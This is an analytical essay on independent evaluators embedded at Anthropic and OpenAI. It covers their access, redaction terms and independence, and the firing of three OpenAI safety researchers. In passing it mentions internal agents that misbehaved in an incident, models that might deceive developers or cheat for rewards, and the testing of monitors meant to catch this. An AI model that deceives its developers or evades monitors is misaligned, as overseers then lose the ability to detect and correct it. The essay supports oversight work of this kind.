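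Around the same time, METR tried reviewing whole companies without working from their offices. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text the models write as they reason. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. But each company had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it.

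After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators also had far too much material for a few people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR published a detailed report in late August, but a six-day investigation after the incident is a poor substitute for having access beforehand.

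### The September pledges

In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

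Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that they have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

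METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

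OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with its own terms. Apollo will examine the four claims above, using selected models, training data and records from monitors, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

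| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models undermine OpenAI's controls and whether it would notice | One large training run; a test of monitors is also planned | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
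| Payment | None | — | None | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | — |
| Editorial control | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — | Transluce's; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | Goodfire will publish some findings |
| Unreleased models | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and saved versions | Saved versions from the chosen run | At least one, but Transluce can't publish results about it | — |
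| Disputes | METR can criticise redactions in public | Apollo can explain in public how limits affected its work | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | — |

A dash means no information is available; the parties may still have agreed terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out programme-wide procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR's usual policy of refusing payment applies to this work.

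On these terms, Anthropic has come fairly close to keeping Amodei's promise, but OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked good partners, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

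Charnock and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, with continuous assessments and a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refused a request would have to explain why. Only METR's work at Anthropic is clearly meant to be continuous. Transluce and OpenAI's six-week pilot could still be a reasonable way to begin, since neither has done this much before, and they intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

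### Who decides what the evaluators see

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx said none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

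An evaluator can only ask for things it knows about. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, and no list of documents would have led the evaluator to ask about it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list.

Even when an employee reveals something, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There's a decent reason for this rule, since employees can be wrong about what happens on other teams. But it also lets OpenAI delay the publication of anything awkward.

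OpenAI also has some power over who does the assessing. Transluce staff need its approval to work inside the company, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some vetting is reasonable before people get access to a frontier model, but a company could use it to exclude its toughest critics, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had.

The restriction on internal models is the hardest to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish any results about that model. The case for embedding evaluators began with agents OpenAI was testing internally. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving its developers, it could tell the company and its board but not the public.

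Defenders can fairly reply that these evaluators, unlike many earlier ones, have the right to describe the limits of their own work. OpenAI had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June, whereas Transluce will list what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, and it considers such rights an essential part of its agreement.

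A published list of refusals helps journalists and legislators work out what to ask about next, for example if OpenAI refused to give Transluce the records of a particular training run. The right to publish refusals works less well when each refusal looks reasonable on its own. It doesn't help with anything the evaluators never learned existed, and it has no effect if nobody reads the list.

OpenAI told NPR that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic wrote in September that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Both companies are mostly right, though the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published minimum conditions, which Transluce will use to describe the terms of its pilot.

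Access does not guarantee that a company will act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about building models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies make one senior employee formally responsible for the response and publish which recommendations they intend to follow. They also propose that evaluators eventually report serious unresolved problems to a government body.

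### Can METR check Anthropic?

The terms at Anthropic are better, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges even calls the plan so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

Gyges questions METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if the rules for financial auditors applied to it.

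METR's record is fairly good evidence on whether outsiders can get the access they need. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

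On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating the company's research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to AI that builds better AI by itself, and led to calls for regulation. Evaluators with friends at a company can evidently still publish findings that embarrass it, though nobody can tell whether METR would have been harsher without those friendships.

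The point about staffing is harder to answer. Suppose that Anthropic's internal agents complete a million tasks a month and seriously misbehave in ten of them. If each of METR's six staff reads the records of 100 tasks a day for 20 days, they will read 12,000 in a month. The chance that they see none of the ten is about:

(1 − 10/1,000,000)^12,000 ≈ 89%

Six people can't monitor a company by doing all the reading themselves. They have to test the company's monitors, as METR did in March, or have AI systems read for them, as METR did at OpenAI with mixed results. Either way, their skill matters at least as much as their number. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

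Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic volunteered for this arrangement and can end it. Ending it would look very bad, especially now that the company has public shareholders, but the report METR was about to publish might look worse.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. It may also overstate how well bank examiners work. In 2012, about 110 of them were working inside JPMorgan Chase when traders in one of its units made bets that lost the bank roughly $6 billion. Legal authority and a large staff didn't help because, as The New York Times reported, regulators had not placed any examiners in that unit's offices.

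The same weakness is more obvious in OpenAI's agreement with METR, because METR's first assessment covers only one training run. That run is OpenAI's largest, which is a sensible place to start, but serious problems could begin in a smaller one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Employees may be less willing since October, when OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a breach of trust.

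OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say publicly what the three had done. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) also reported the company's explanation.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter the three researchers sent to OpenAI's oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from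 what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company can legitimately object to how someone shared information, even with an investigator it invited, and may be unable to explain why without revealing more. It is also possible that OpenAI punished people for being too frank with METR. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers say they fear the affair has already discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

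That fear seems reasonable whichever account is true. An OpenAI engineer with something to tell METR now knows that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, but doesn't know which rule the colleague broke. The list of approved employees may help a little, since people on it can be confident they are allowed to talk. But the company writes the list, and the people with the most worrying things to say may not be on it.

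### Do methods move as well as findings?

An evaluator's report can identify a fault in a developer's current model, but if the developer learns the evaluator's method, it can look for the same fault in later models without help. Apollo and Transluce are at OpenAI mainly to produce findings. Goodfire's primary audience, in the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, is instead OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use its work to make their models safer.

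By working inside OpenAI, Goodfire gets much of what helped SLAM and Astrée get adopted, including a user with a real problem and access to that user's system. OpenAI also employs many researchers who can judge the results. And because Goodfire will develop its methods on frontier training runs, it will quickly find out if something that works on small models fails on large ones.

If this goes well, though, Goodfire will become a worse judge of OpenAI's training, because it would be assessing a process it had helped to build. American law restricts what auditors can sell to their clients because of this kind of conflict. OpenAI has partly avoided the problem by asking Apollo and METR to look for misbehaviour separately. Goodfire's role is still closer to contract work than to independent assessment, though contract work may be what is needed to get a method adopted.

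The other evaluators could still pass on methods while they work. Transluce can run some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's staff may want to keep the ones they find useful.

The assessments at OpenAI are too recent to have produced reports, and Transluce's was due to start only in early December. The best example so far of a method spreading from one company to another is METR's test of monitors, which METR piloted at Anthropic in March 2026. By November, METR had run a similar exercise with OpenAI, which has preliminarily agreed to a second round. That spread took less than a year, which supports the case for independent institutes, though the test is another assurance method and METR still runs it.
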